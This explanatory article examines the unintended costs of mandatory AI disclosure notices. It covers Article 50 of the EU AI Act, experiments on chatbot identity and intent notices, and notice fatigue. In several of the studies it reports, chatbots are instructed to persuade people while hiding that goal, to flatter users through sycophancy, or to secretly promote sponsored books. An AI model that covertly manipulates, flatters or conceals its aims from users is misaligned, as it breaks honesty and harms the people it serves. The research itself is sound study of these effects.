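# Hidden costs of mandatory AI disclosure notices

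## What AI disclosure notices are and what they are meant to do

An AI disclosure notice is a statement, required by a law or other rule, about the presence, workings or risks of an AI system. Examples include a line at the top of a chat window telling a customer that software will answer, a caption saying that AI altered a video, and a developer's report on what a new model can do. The discloser is the party that must give the notice, and the recipient is the person or public body it addresses.

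Disclosure is a light form of regulation. The law firm Paul Weiss points out that the European rules require transparency about AI but do not restrict what anyone may use it for. The discloser pays for compliance, mostly in staff time, software and legal advice, and lawmakers can see that cost when they draft the rule. A hidden cost is a harm that the notice itself causes and that lawmakers did not count. For example, readers may think less of an accurate article because it carries a label, or stop reading warnings because they have seen too many.

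### The four duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out the EU's main everyday AI notices. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide responsibility for them between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than purely personal purposes.

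| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | The AI is obvious; the law authorises the system for fighting crime (unless the public uses it to report offences) |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin | Provider | Help with standard editing; no substantial change to the user's material; crime-fighting |
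| Tell people that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them | Deployer | The law permits the system for fighting crime |
| Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Crime-fighting; text that has had human review and for which someone holds editorial responsibility; a lighter form of label for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |

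Article 50 requires an identity notice for interactive systems, which states only that the recipient is dealing with an AI system. It does not require an intent notice, which would also state what the operator has instructed the system to achieve with the recipient, such as talking a customer out of cancelling a subscription. The closest it comes is under the European Commission's reading, which requires an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as bookings or negotiations, to disclose on whose behalf it acts. Providers may choose the form of the notice, but a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant" alone. The narrow exception for obvious cases covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a help-desk chatbot on a public website.

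Machine-readable marks are read by software rather than directly by people. The provider must embed a watermark or signed metadata in the output and give people a way to detect it. The duty covers summarising a text but not translating it or correcting its grammar. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the technical details. According to Paul Weiss, the code generally requires signatories to combine at least two marking techniques, because no single technique yet meets the Act's standard, and about 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July 2026.

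The duty on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation covers systems that infer people's feelings or intentions from their biometric data, or use that data to sort people into groups such as age bands. A sign at the entrance to an exhibition room can satisfy this duty. The deployer must disclose that the system is running but, under this article at least, need not explain why.

Deepfakes and public-interest text need an AI label, which is a visible notice (or a spoken one, for pure audio) that AI made or altered the content. The hidden watermark does not meet this requirement. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles an existing person, thing, place or event, and that someone could wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, and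 no intent to deceive is required. A realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff therefore needs a label, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

A good deal of realistic AI material can still circulate lawfully without a visible label. A private person who makes a deepfake for non-professional reasons and posts it on social media does not have to label it. Platforms that merely pass on other people's content are not deployers, and the Commission can only encourage them to preserve marks and labels. No one has to go back and label deepfakes made before the duty began.

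Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose generative systems were already on the market four extra months, for the marking requirement only. That transition ended on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Fines for breaches reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that common technical standards for marking were still unfinished on 2 December, and that Poland's AI enforcement office, at work since 28 October, was the first national one in the EU to be fully set up.

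Other jurisdictions have similar requirements. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI where a reasonable person might think it was human. The state's AI Transparency Act, which legislators delayed until 2 August 2026, requires large generative-AI providers to embed marks of origin and offer a detection tool. New York has required operators of AI companions to give identity notices since November 2025. China's labelling measures of September 2025 require both visible labels and metadata marks, and give platforms a role in checking them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, requires advance notice of generative and "high-impact" AI and labels on realistic synthetic media, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. California and New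 York also have laws on reporting by developers of the most capable models.

### Four kinds of recipient

These laws group notices by technology. Grouping them by recipient is more useful for judging whether a notice works, because recipients differ in what they can do with the information.

Notices to the public reach anyone who talks to a chatbot or scrolls past a synthetic video. They have little time and no special training, and their options are simply to carry on, leave, or believe or doubt the content.

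Other notices tell the audience of a piece of work, such as a client, editor or teacher, that a particular person used AI to produce it. The audience then judges both the work and the person who made it. In these cases the discloser is often an individual with a reputation to lose, and the rule may come from an employer, a journal or a school as easily as from a parliament.

Job applicants and borrowers receive notices about systems that score them. Separately from Article 50, the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used. The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules on high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. Some disclosure rules also reveal what the system measures, which gives applicants a reason to change those characteristics.

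Overseers are the regulators, auditors and professionals who check a system and step in when it fails. They mostly receive documents rather than labels. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the separate code for general-purpose models concerns documentation for the EU's AI Office, national authorities and the companies that build on those models. Overseers can demand more information or impose a penalty, but only if they can understand the information they have.

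### From notice to conduct

For any of these notices to achieve its purpose, the discloser must give it, and the recipient must notice it, understand it, judge better because of it and act on that judgement. For example, a pensioner might end a call with a cloned voice, or a regulator might delay a release. The legal texts cover the early steps in some detail. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a clear notice must be noticeable and easy to understand, and a notice that people can easily miss under normal conditions does not qualify. The guidelines state the later steps as a hope that people will make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the source is, so the aim is to reduce unjustified suspicion as well as unjustified faith.

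A little arithmetic shows why the later links matter so much. Let *n* be the share of recipients who notice a label and *u* the share of those who understand it. Among the people who get that far, let *g* be the share whose judgement improves and *w* the share whose judgement gets worse, with *B* the value of an improved judgement and *H* the harm of a worsened one. The average effect per recipient is then

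*n* × *u* × (*g* × *B* − *w* × *H*).

The rates of noticing and understanding scale the result, but the bracketed term determines whether it is a gain or a loss. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of recipients notice the label, 80% of those understand it, and of these 30% judge better and 10% judge worse, with *B* and *H* both equal to 1. The label then yields a net gain of about ten judgements per hundred recipients. If the 30% and the 10% are swapped, it yields a net loss of about ten per hundred, and making the label more prominent increases the loss. The formula omits people who draw conclusions from a missing label and people who have learned from one notice to ignore the next.

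Disclosure rules can do unintended harm at every stage, starting before any recipient sees the work. Ekaterina Jussupow of TU Darmstadt, Kevin Bauer of Goethe University Frankfurt and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants made pictures with a text-to-image generator. Participants had different expectations about who would judge the pictures and whether the judges would be told about the AI. According to Rhein-Main-Universitäten's *When Transparency Changes Creativity*, those who expected disclosure to a lay audience wrote prompts with 31.9% fewer words and reported 13.9% less effort, because they worried that the audience would not recognise their contribution. With an expert jury, the effects were small and no longer statistically significant. Prompt length is a rough measure of creative work, and raters found the pictures made under expected disclosure more novel but less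 attractive. Still, the finding suggests that a rule meant to make human authorship visible may lead people to contribute less.

The drawback at the noticing stage is notice fatigue, in which people become less attentive and responsive to notices as they repeatedly see the same or similar ones. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and considers a single prominent identity notice enough in most settings. A notice that everyone ignores is useless, but it becomes harmful when the habit of ignoring it leads people to ignore a warning that matters.

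Once some content carries AI labels, people may also assume that the rest is genuine, which is called the implied authenticity effect. This inference is unsound because private deepfakes and older material are exempt from labeling, and fraudsters are unlikely to comply. As a result, the labels may lend credibility to the content people should most distrust.

Two costs can arise when a disclosure notice changes people's judgement. The first is algorithm aversion, a preference for a human source over an algorithmic one even when the algorithm does as well or better. A patient who rejects good advice after learning that software produced it has understood the notice but is worse off. The second is the trust penalty, the loss of trust that a person or organisation suffers for disclosing the use of AI. Anyone who expects this penalty has a reason not to disclose. Overseers can make the opposite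 error and trust a system too much, because extensive documentation can reassure them without helping them find faults.

The last link is conduct, where a notice may do harm because recipients understand it, so larger type or plainer language would not help. Applicants who learn how a system scores them may turn to strategic gaming, which means getting a better decision by changing what the system measures but not the quality it is meant to measure. A detailed report on a powerful model may create an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information, because someone could use the report to do damage.

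### The case for disclosure

There are still two different reasons to require notices. The first is that disclosure can serve other goals. The European Commission wants to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, large-scale manipulation and fraud, and to protect democratic processes and trust in the information people rely on. Many frauds depend on the victim not knowing that a voice or face is synthetic, and a person who does know can ask for other proof. Marking can also work without the public's attention, because platforms, researchers, journalists and authorities can use machine-readable marks to trace synthetic content even if ordinary viewers never check them. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) again gives reducing deception and manipulation as the purpose. Experiments are needed to test whether a particular notice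 achieves this.

The other reason for disclosure does not depend on experimental evidence. The Commission also says that transparency upholds personal autonomy and human dignity, and it refers to a "right to be informed" when explaining why the exception for obvious AI must be narrow. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, describes this as a right to know when a machine made content that could pass for real. If someone confides in an AI that she believes is a human counsellor, concealment takes away her choice of whom to confide in, even if the advice is excellent and she never finds out. On this view, evidence that people walk away from a machine once they know about it is no objection to telling them, because walking away is one of the choices the right protects.

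The Act does not treat the right as absolute. An AI-written article needs a label only if no editor has checked it, even though readers of a checked article know no more about its origin. The exemption for private deepfakes leaves viewers equally uninformed. These exceptions make more sense as judgements about risk and accountability than as limits on a right owed to every recipient. A defender can answer that rights often give way to other rights, and the Commission does cite freedom of expression and of the arts to justify lighter labels on creative works.

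How much each hidden cost matters also depends on which of the two reasons for disclosure one accepts. Notice fatigue and the implied authenticity effect count against a notice under either reason, because someone who overlooks or misreads a statement has not been usefully informed. Algorithm aversion counts mainly against disclosure as a means to an end, because people with a right to know are also free to use the knowledge badly. Information hazards endanger third parties, and one person's right to be informed does not settle how much danger others must accept.

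## Chatbots that must say they are machines

The identity notice is the shortest notice that Article 50 requires. Two experiments from 2019 suggested that such a notice had a serious drawback, because people who received it bought less from a machine or cooperated less with it. An experiment from July 2026, the week before Article 50 took effect, found that the notice made practically no difference to how far a chatbot changed people's minds. Either result could trouble a lawmaker, because the notice does harm if it drives people away from a useful machine, and it fails to serve one of the main purposes the European Commission gave it if a manipulative machine stays as persuasive as before.

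### Sales calls and a cooperation game

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo of Temple University and three colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Each customer was randomly assigned to a human worker or a voice chatbot. Some bots identified themselves at the start of the conversation, some later and some not at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Bots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by 79.7%, to about four-fifths of what inexperienced staff sold.

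Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and kept the call short. They thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The effect was weaker among customers with experience of AI and when the bot disclosed late that it was a machine. European firms cannot delay disclosure, because Article 50 requires the notice by the first interaction. Luo's forecast in Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020) that disclosed chatbots "are not going anywhere currently" has proved wrong.

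Purchases measure the seller's success, and a customer who hangs up on a machine may have lost nothing. The fall in sales is therefore a hidden cost only to the extent that the product would have benefited her. Bots also don't always perform as well as people on the phone. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied calls urging late borrowers to repay and found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones, perhaps because borrowers feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

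The size of the effect also varies a great deal. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), a voice bot called 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, and an identity notice at the start of the call lowered the probability of a response by only about 11%. Xu and colleagues also added interjections and filler words to the bot's speech. These raised the response probability by more than 5.6%, and they still improved results when the bot also identified itself. A firm can therefore obey the rule and offset some of the notice's effect by making its bot sound more like a person, which works somewhat against the purpose of the notice.

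In the other early experiment, the notice left the people who received it worse off. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports on 698 people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Participants played at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot running the learning algorithm S++. The researchers told about half of them the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite, so some people played with a bot they took for a human and others with a human they took for a bot. This design separates the effect of what the partner is from the effect of what the player believes it is.

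The S++ bots rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection, and people cooperated 46% of the time with bots against 41% with humans. But revealing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to wipe out this advantage. The gap was not significant in the first round, appeared in the second regardless of what the partner had done in the first, and did not close over the 50 rounds. It also reinforced itself, because S++ lowers its expectations when a partner defects and then becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Players who cooperated more earned more, with a correlation of 0.58 among those who had bot partners, so suspicion lowered players' earnings. The researchers told a further 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made no difference.

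Recent work with language models partly confirms the pattern. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that fairness, trust and cooperation in two-player economic games fell when ChatGPT took over the partner's decisions, though not when players were unsure whether they faced a person or a model. But people can overcome the prejudice if they can compare human and AI partners. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) let players choose between the two in three experiments with 975 people. The bots behaved better than the humans, but when nobody knew which partners were bots, players credited the humans for the better behavior. Disclosure made players avoid the bots at first and then helped them learn which kind of partner to trust. Players in the prisoner's dilemma could not make this comparison because they had only one kind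 of partner.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Both experiments from 2019 belong to a longer line of research on algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it forecasts better than a human. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that one cause may be a wish for perfect predictions, which leaves little tolerance for a machine's mistakes. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. In their research, people followed identical advice more readily when they believed it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that both attitudes depend on context, and that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field.

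Whether people prefer an AI or a human informant seems to depend a good deal on the type of question. *A race to belief* (2025) asked people to choose between the two and fitted a model in which evidence builds up over time towards one choice. On factual questions it built up quickly towards the AI, at an average rate of −1.26, and on social questions it built up towards the human, at 0.70. The starting point was 0.52, close to neutral, so people in this experiment did not begin with a settled dislike of machines.

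Studies of writing give conflicting results too. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews several in which people preferred AI-written answers or advertisements when they didn't know the source, but this preference weakened once they learned it. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads*, which combined a field experiment on social media with a survey experiment, found that disclosing ChatGPT's role had a positive effect. An identity notice can therefore raise or lower trust. Raising it does harm if people then defer to the system when it is wrong.

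### An identity notice and an intent notice compared

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the kind of notice that Article 50 requires against a fuller one. They assigned each of 1,500 UK adults one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated the proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a bot for two to six turns, and rated the proposal again. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and instructed the bot to win support with facts and evidence without revealing that this was its goal.

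A control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first spent at least ten seconds on a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they would be talking to a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The last group saw the same card with an added intent notice, which stated that the bot's task was to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. The server running the bot never received participants' group assignments, so the bot could not adapt to them.

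| What participants saw | Participants | Average shift towards the policy | Knew afterwards that it was an AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 509 | 12.6 points | 98% |
| Identity notice | 494 | 13.1 points | 99% |
| Identity notice plus intent notice | 497 | 6.3 points | 99% |

Failing to find a difference between two groups is weak evidence that there is none, because a small or noisy experiment can miss real effects. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. Before collecting any data, they set a margin of 3.7 points in either direction, about 0.15 of a standard deviation. They could call the groups equivalent only if the data contradicted both the hypothesis that the identity notice lowered persuasion by at least 3.7 points and the hypothesis that it raised persuasion by at least that much.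 In practice, this means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to fit inside the margin. After adjustment for people's initial attitudes, the difference was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside the margin. The notice might still have reduced a shift of about 13 points by two, but it is very unlikely to have reduced it by a third.

Participants who saw the notice had noticed it, since 97.8% of them remembered it. The more likely explanation is that they already knew the bot was an AI. Almost everyone in the control group recognised this without being told, presumably from the bot's polished and information-heavy style, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing a label. The experiment therefore measured the effect of telling people something nearly all of them had already worked out. That is a realistic test for text chatbots in 2026 but a poor guide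 to phone calls, where a good synthetic voice can pass for a person.

The intent notice cut the shift roughly in half, and the estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 proposals. Recipients were more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and argued back more in their heads. In their messages, 15.5% of recipients explicitly disagreed, compared with 7.1% of the control group. They did not become noticeably angrier. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, an established theory in marketing research that people resist attempts to influence them once they recognise them.

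The size of this effect is uncertain. The notice included the bot's aim, its method and its order to hide the aim, and that order is damning in itself. A campaign whose bot had no such order could give a much milder notice, which might have a smaller effect. The researchers also used a single model and a single style of persuasion, and chose proposals on which an earlier study had found people easy to persuade. They observed only one conversation per person, so the effect could fade with repetition. Because participants had to complete two rounds of chat, the experiment could not show how many would otherwise have left.

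### Does a notice work only when it carries news?

If the identity notice failed because people already knew they were talking to a machine, it should matter where they do not know. The sales calls fit this prediction, as does the cooperation game, in which players depended on the experimenters for information about their partner.

Written messages do not fit this pattern. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,601 Americans, each of whom read one in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but one group was told that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third was told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no significant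 difference to that rise, to how accurate people judged the message to be, or to their willingness to share it. The label was new information to most people, since only 31% of the group without one thought AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. Across the AI and human labels, 92.0% of participants believed what the label said, according to the revised figure in the journal version (2026).

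Any hidden effect of the label was probably small. The 95% interval for the AI label, compared with no label, extends to a 1.73-point reduction in support. Even if that reduction came entirely from the 69% who had not already identified the author as AI, it would average about 2.5 points among them, a quarter of the average shift. However, the label described the model as an expert, which may have offset some distrust.

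To have an effect, then, a disclosure must tell people something new about the source that also bears on their decision. Someone deciding whether to buy from a caller or cooperate with a partner must predict how the other party will behave, and whether that party is a machine is relevant to the prediction. Someone reading an argument about drug imports, however, can judge the argument directly. The same seems to be true in conversation. Boissin and colleagues (2025), cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, found chatbots about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking with an AI or a human.

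A notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade helps readers judge its argument, because it gives them a reason to suspect a one-sided selection of facts. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a short general warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. This detail had no significant additional effect, though the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Many people presumably already know that a company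 can instruct a chatbot to persuade them, and the British participants knew that a campaign had sent theirs. A warning at the right moment may work mainly by reminding people of what they already know.

Other warnings have failed even though they were relevant and timely. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, a second saw a simple identity notice, a third saw a warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning plus a statement that such validation had harmed people's relationships and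 well-being.

The identity notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The stronger warnings lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people somewhat less inclined to use it again. But people remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and they were no readier to apologise or make amends. The interval for the strongest warning rules out an increase of more than 0.09 standard deviations in readiness to make amends. The result on being in the right is less conclusive, because the same warning could have had an effect of up to 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting.

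A shopping experiment gave a similar result. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, with a random fifth of the catalogue secretly sponsored. Readers who used an ordinary search page picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to chance. Those who consulted a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books picked one 61.2% of the time. With an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels on the books, the figure was 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Afterwards the researchers revealed the sponsorship to everyone and offered a dollar for the book. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, and by just as much among readers who had already seen the warning and the labels. These readers seem to have read the notice without connecting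 it to their own choice.

Warnings also failed when people wrote with a biased AI assistant. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public questions with an assistant whose suggested completions favoured one side, and their views moved towards that side. The researchers warned people before or after the task, but Mor Naaman, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

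Warnings may have worked against the political chatbots because those chatbots made claims, which a forewarned person can dispute. Validation, a well-described novel and a half-finished sentence offer much less to dispute. Politics as a subject does not explain the difference, since Marvel and Ju (2026), cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that warnings also failed to stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in their wording, models and outcomes. Testing it would require an experiment that kept the warning constant and varied only how the chatbot influenced people.

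### The cost of a notice that does nothing

Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings "may offer a false sense of protection" if they change how users see a chatbot but not how much it influences them. If an identity notice reassured users, they should find the chatbot warmer, feel less manipulated or change their minds more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked all three and found that any effect was small, within 5.2 points on a 100-point scale for warmth and within 0.4 points on a seven-point scale for manipulation. False reassurance is more plausible among users who read a sycophancy warning, because they trust the chatbot less and may believe they have already allowed for its flattery.

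The reassurance is more likely to affect lawmakers and the public. An identity notice takes the discloser little effort and is easy for a regulator to check, and once a law requires it, the problem of manipulative chatbots can seem to have been dealt with. Ibrahim and colleagues would prefer that developers change the models, for example so that a chatbot asks questions about a quarrel before taking sides. That takes more work, and a developer that can meet its legal duty with one line of text has less reason to do it. This is an argument about political incentives, which the experiments did not measure. The AI Act also somewhat weakens the argument, because a separate article prohibits systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques in ways that cause significant harm.

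A null result for persuasion is also weak evidence about whether people have a right to an identity notice. People care what they are talking to when the relationship is the purpose of the conversation. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026), 492 people took part in a text-based exchange designed to create closeness. In the more personal conversations, AI labelled as human produced stronger feelings of closeness than real people did. The AI label reduced those feelings but did not eliminate them. If people have a right to know what they are talking to, that reduction is not an objection to the notice.

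### The cost of a notice that works

A rule requiring intent notices would apply to honest chatbots as well as deceptive ones, a problem Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise. Health agencies and election offices also want to change minds, and chatbots can be good at it. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the intent notice also made people find the methods of the campaign behind the bot less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. The identity notice had neither effect.

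Suppose an intent notice halves the influence of every persuasive chatbot. If 70 of every 100 changes of mind bring people closer to the truth, the notice prevents 35 good changes and 15 bad ones. If only 30 do, those numbers are reversed. Whether the rule does more good than harm therefore depends on who runs persuasive chatbots and how accurate the chatbots are. A chatbot that cites many facts is not necessarily accurate. In fact-checking for the earlier British study on which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr based theirs, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate when it was told to persuade with a lot of information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

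Ideally, a notice would weaken misleading chatbots more than truthful ones. Orchinik and Rand's results are slightly encouraging, because their warning had no significant effect on trust in generative AI as a whole. Trust fell by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a 2.35-point fall to a 0.69-point rise. But they tested only contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and left the effect on beneficial persuasion to later research.

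Exempting public bodies would avoid the loss, but it would also let governments persuade citizens without admitting it, and someone would have to decide which campaigns were honest. A public agency can answer sceptical readers with evidence, and the British experiment suggests that about half the persuasive effect remains after full disclosure.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider the opposite policy, allowing machines to hide their nature where this leads to better cooperation. They compare it to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen to prevent prejudice. The main difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that a bot cannot ask each person for permission to pass as human without revealing what it is. Society would have to consent in advance to a deception that no individual could refuse at the time. The policy would offer little benefit for text chatbots that people recognise anyway.

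### Covert persuasion in everyday use

These trade-offs all depend on how much chatbots persuade people in real life. In most political experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a set topic with a bot that was trying to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the bot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other users kept the unmodified bot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

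Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert effect corresponds to about one percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open effect to about 21 points. The covert bot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to create more openings. Passing mentions also achieved little, with an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who encountered the argument.

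This weakens the case for intent notices as a defence against a company that quietly slants its general-purpose chatbot, but it also suggests other safeguards. Users of the slanted bot found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so covert persuasion carries some commercial risk. Any slant also has to appear in the bot's replies, so independent auditors can look for it without relying on users to notice it. The researchers say a determined company might be more persuasive than they were, because their instruction was deliberately restrained, they did not train the model to be more persuasive, and participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. Even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

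The open conversation is harder to dismiss. People rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be an attempt at persuasion than a chat on a neutral subject, and it still persuaded them. People can evidently recognise persuasion without resisting it, though the British and American experiments indicate that an explicit warning at the start helps. Campaign bots that approach voters directly would create this kind of conversation if voters agreed to talk to them.

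Shopping gives chatbots many openings for covert influence because customers raise the subject themselves, so it lacks the natural protection that Velez and colleagues found in politics. When Salvi and colleagues instructed their chatbot to promote sponsored books and conceal that it was doing so, 40.7% of readers chose one, about twice the rate expected by chance. Readers scored an average of only 9.5% on a measure of how accurately they identified the promoted books. Yet a warning combined with visible labels made no significant difference to what people chose in the same shop.

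## Consent banners, security warnings and repeated chatbot reminders

In most experiments on chatbot notices, people saw the notice in a single session. Under disclosure laws, the same people will see similar notices for years. The resulting notice fatigue has at least three causes, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

Habituation is an involuntary weakening of the response to a repeated stimulus. Someone can look straight at a familiar banner without taking in a word. By contrast, people do weigh, at least roughly, how long a notice will take to read, and a customer who skips a long policy may be making a sensible decision. Over-warning means surrounding an important notice with so many trivial ones that people stop expecting any of them to matter. A fresh design can counter habituation, but it will not make a 2,500-word policy quicker to read.

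### What it would cost to read everything

In the late 1990s the US Federal Trade Commission left online privacy largely to the websites themselves. They would publish privacy policies, and customers would compare the policies and choose. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out how long this would take if people actually did it. Their formula is

*T* = *p* × *R* × *n*,

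where *p* is the number of internet users, *R* the time needed to read one policy and *n* the number of different sites a person visits in a year. Policies on the 75 most popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, or ten minutes at a typical reading speed. Audience data suggested about 1,462 sites a year. Reading each policy once would therefore take 244 hours per person, or 40 minutes a day, and 221 million Americans would together spend about 54 billion hours. Skimming would not help much. People who only had to find one basic fact in a policy needed about 6.3 minutes, which still comes to 154 hours a year.

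McDonald and Cranor also valued the reading time at $781 billion a year, when all online advertising in the United States brought in about $21 billion. The dollar figure is much less certain than the hours, because nearly four-fifths of it comes from reading at work, which they valued at twice the average wage, compared with a quarter of the wage for leisure. They also extrapolated the number of sites from weekly and monthly figures, but even their lower bound for reading is 181 hours per person a year.

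Nobody spent those hours, but the estimate explains why people do not read. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. A quick-join button let 74% skip the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that took about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 98% missed clauses that allowed the company to share data with employers and the National Security Agency and that demanded a first-born child as payment.

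### A calculation for AI notices

Most AI notices are a few words long, so the same calculation gives a very different answer. If a person sees *N* notices a day and spends *s* seconds on each, the time spent per year, in hours, is *N* × *s* × 365 ÷ 3,600. The figures below are illustrative assumptions. They count chatbot openings and labelled posts alike, and cover a hypothetical population of 100 million people who all behave like this person every day.

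| Assumed use | Notices a day | Seconds each | Hours per person per year | Hours per year for 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 51 million |
| Moderate | 20 | 2 | 4.1 | 406 million |
| Heavy | 60 | 3 | 18.3 | 1.8 billion |

The moderate user loses about four hours a year, a sixtieth of the time that reading privacy policies would have taken. That time adds up across a population, but it is hardly a reason for any one person to stop reading. A low figure can also mean that the notices have stopped working, because people spend fewer seconds on each one as they get used to them.

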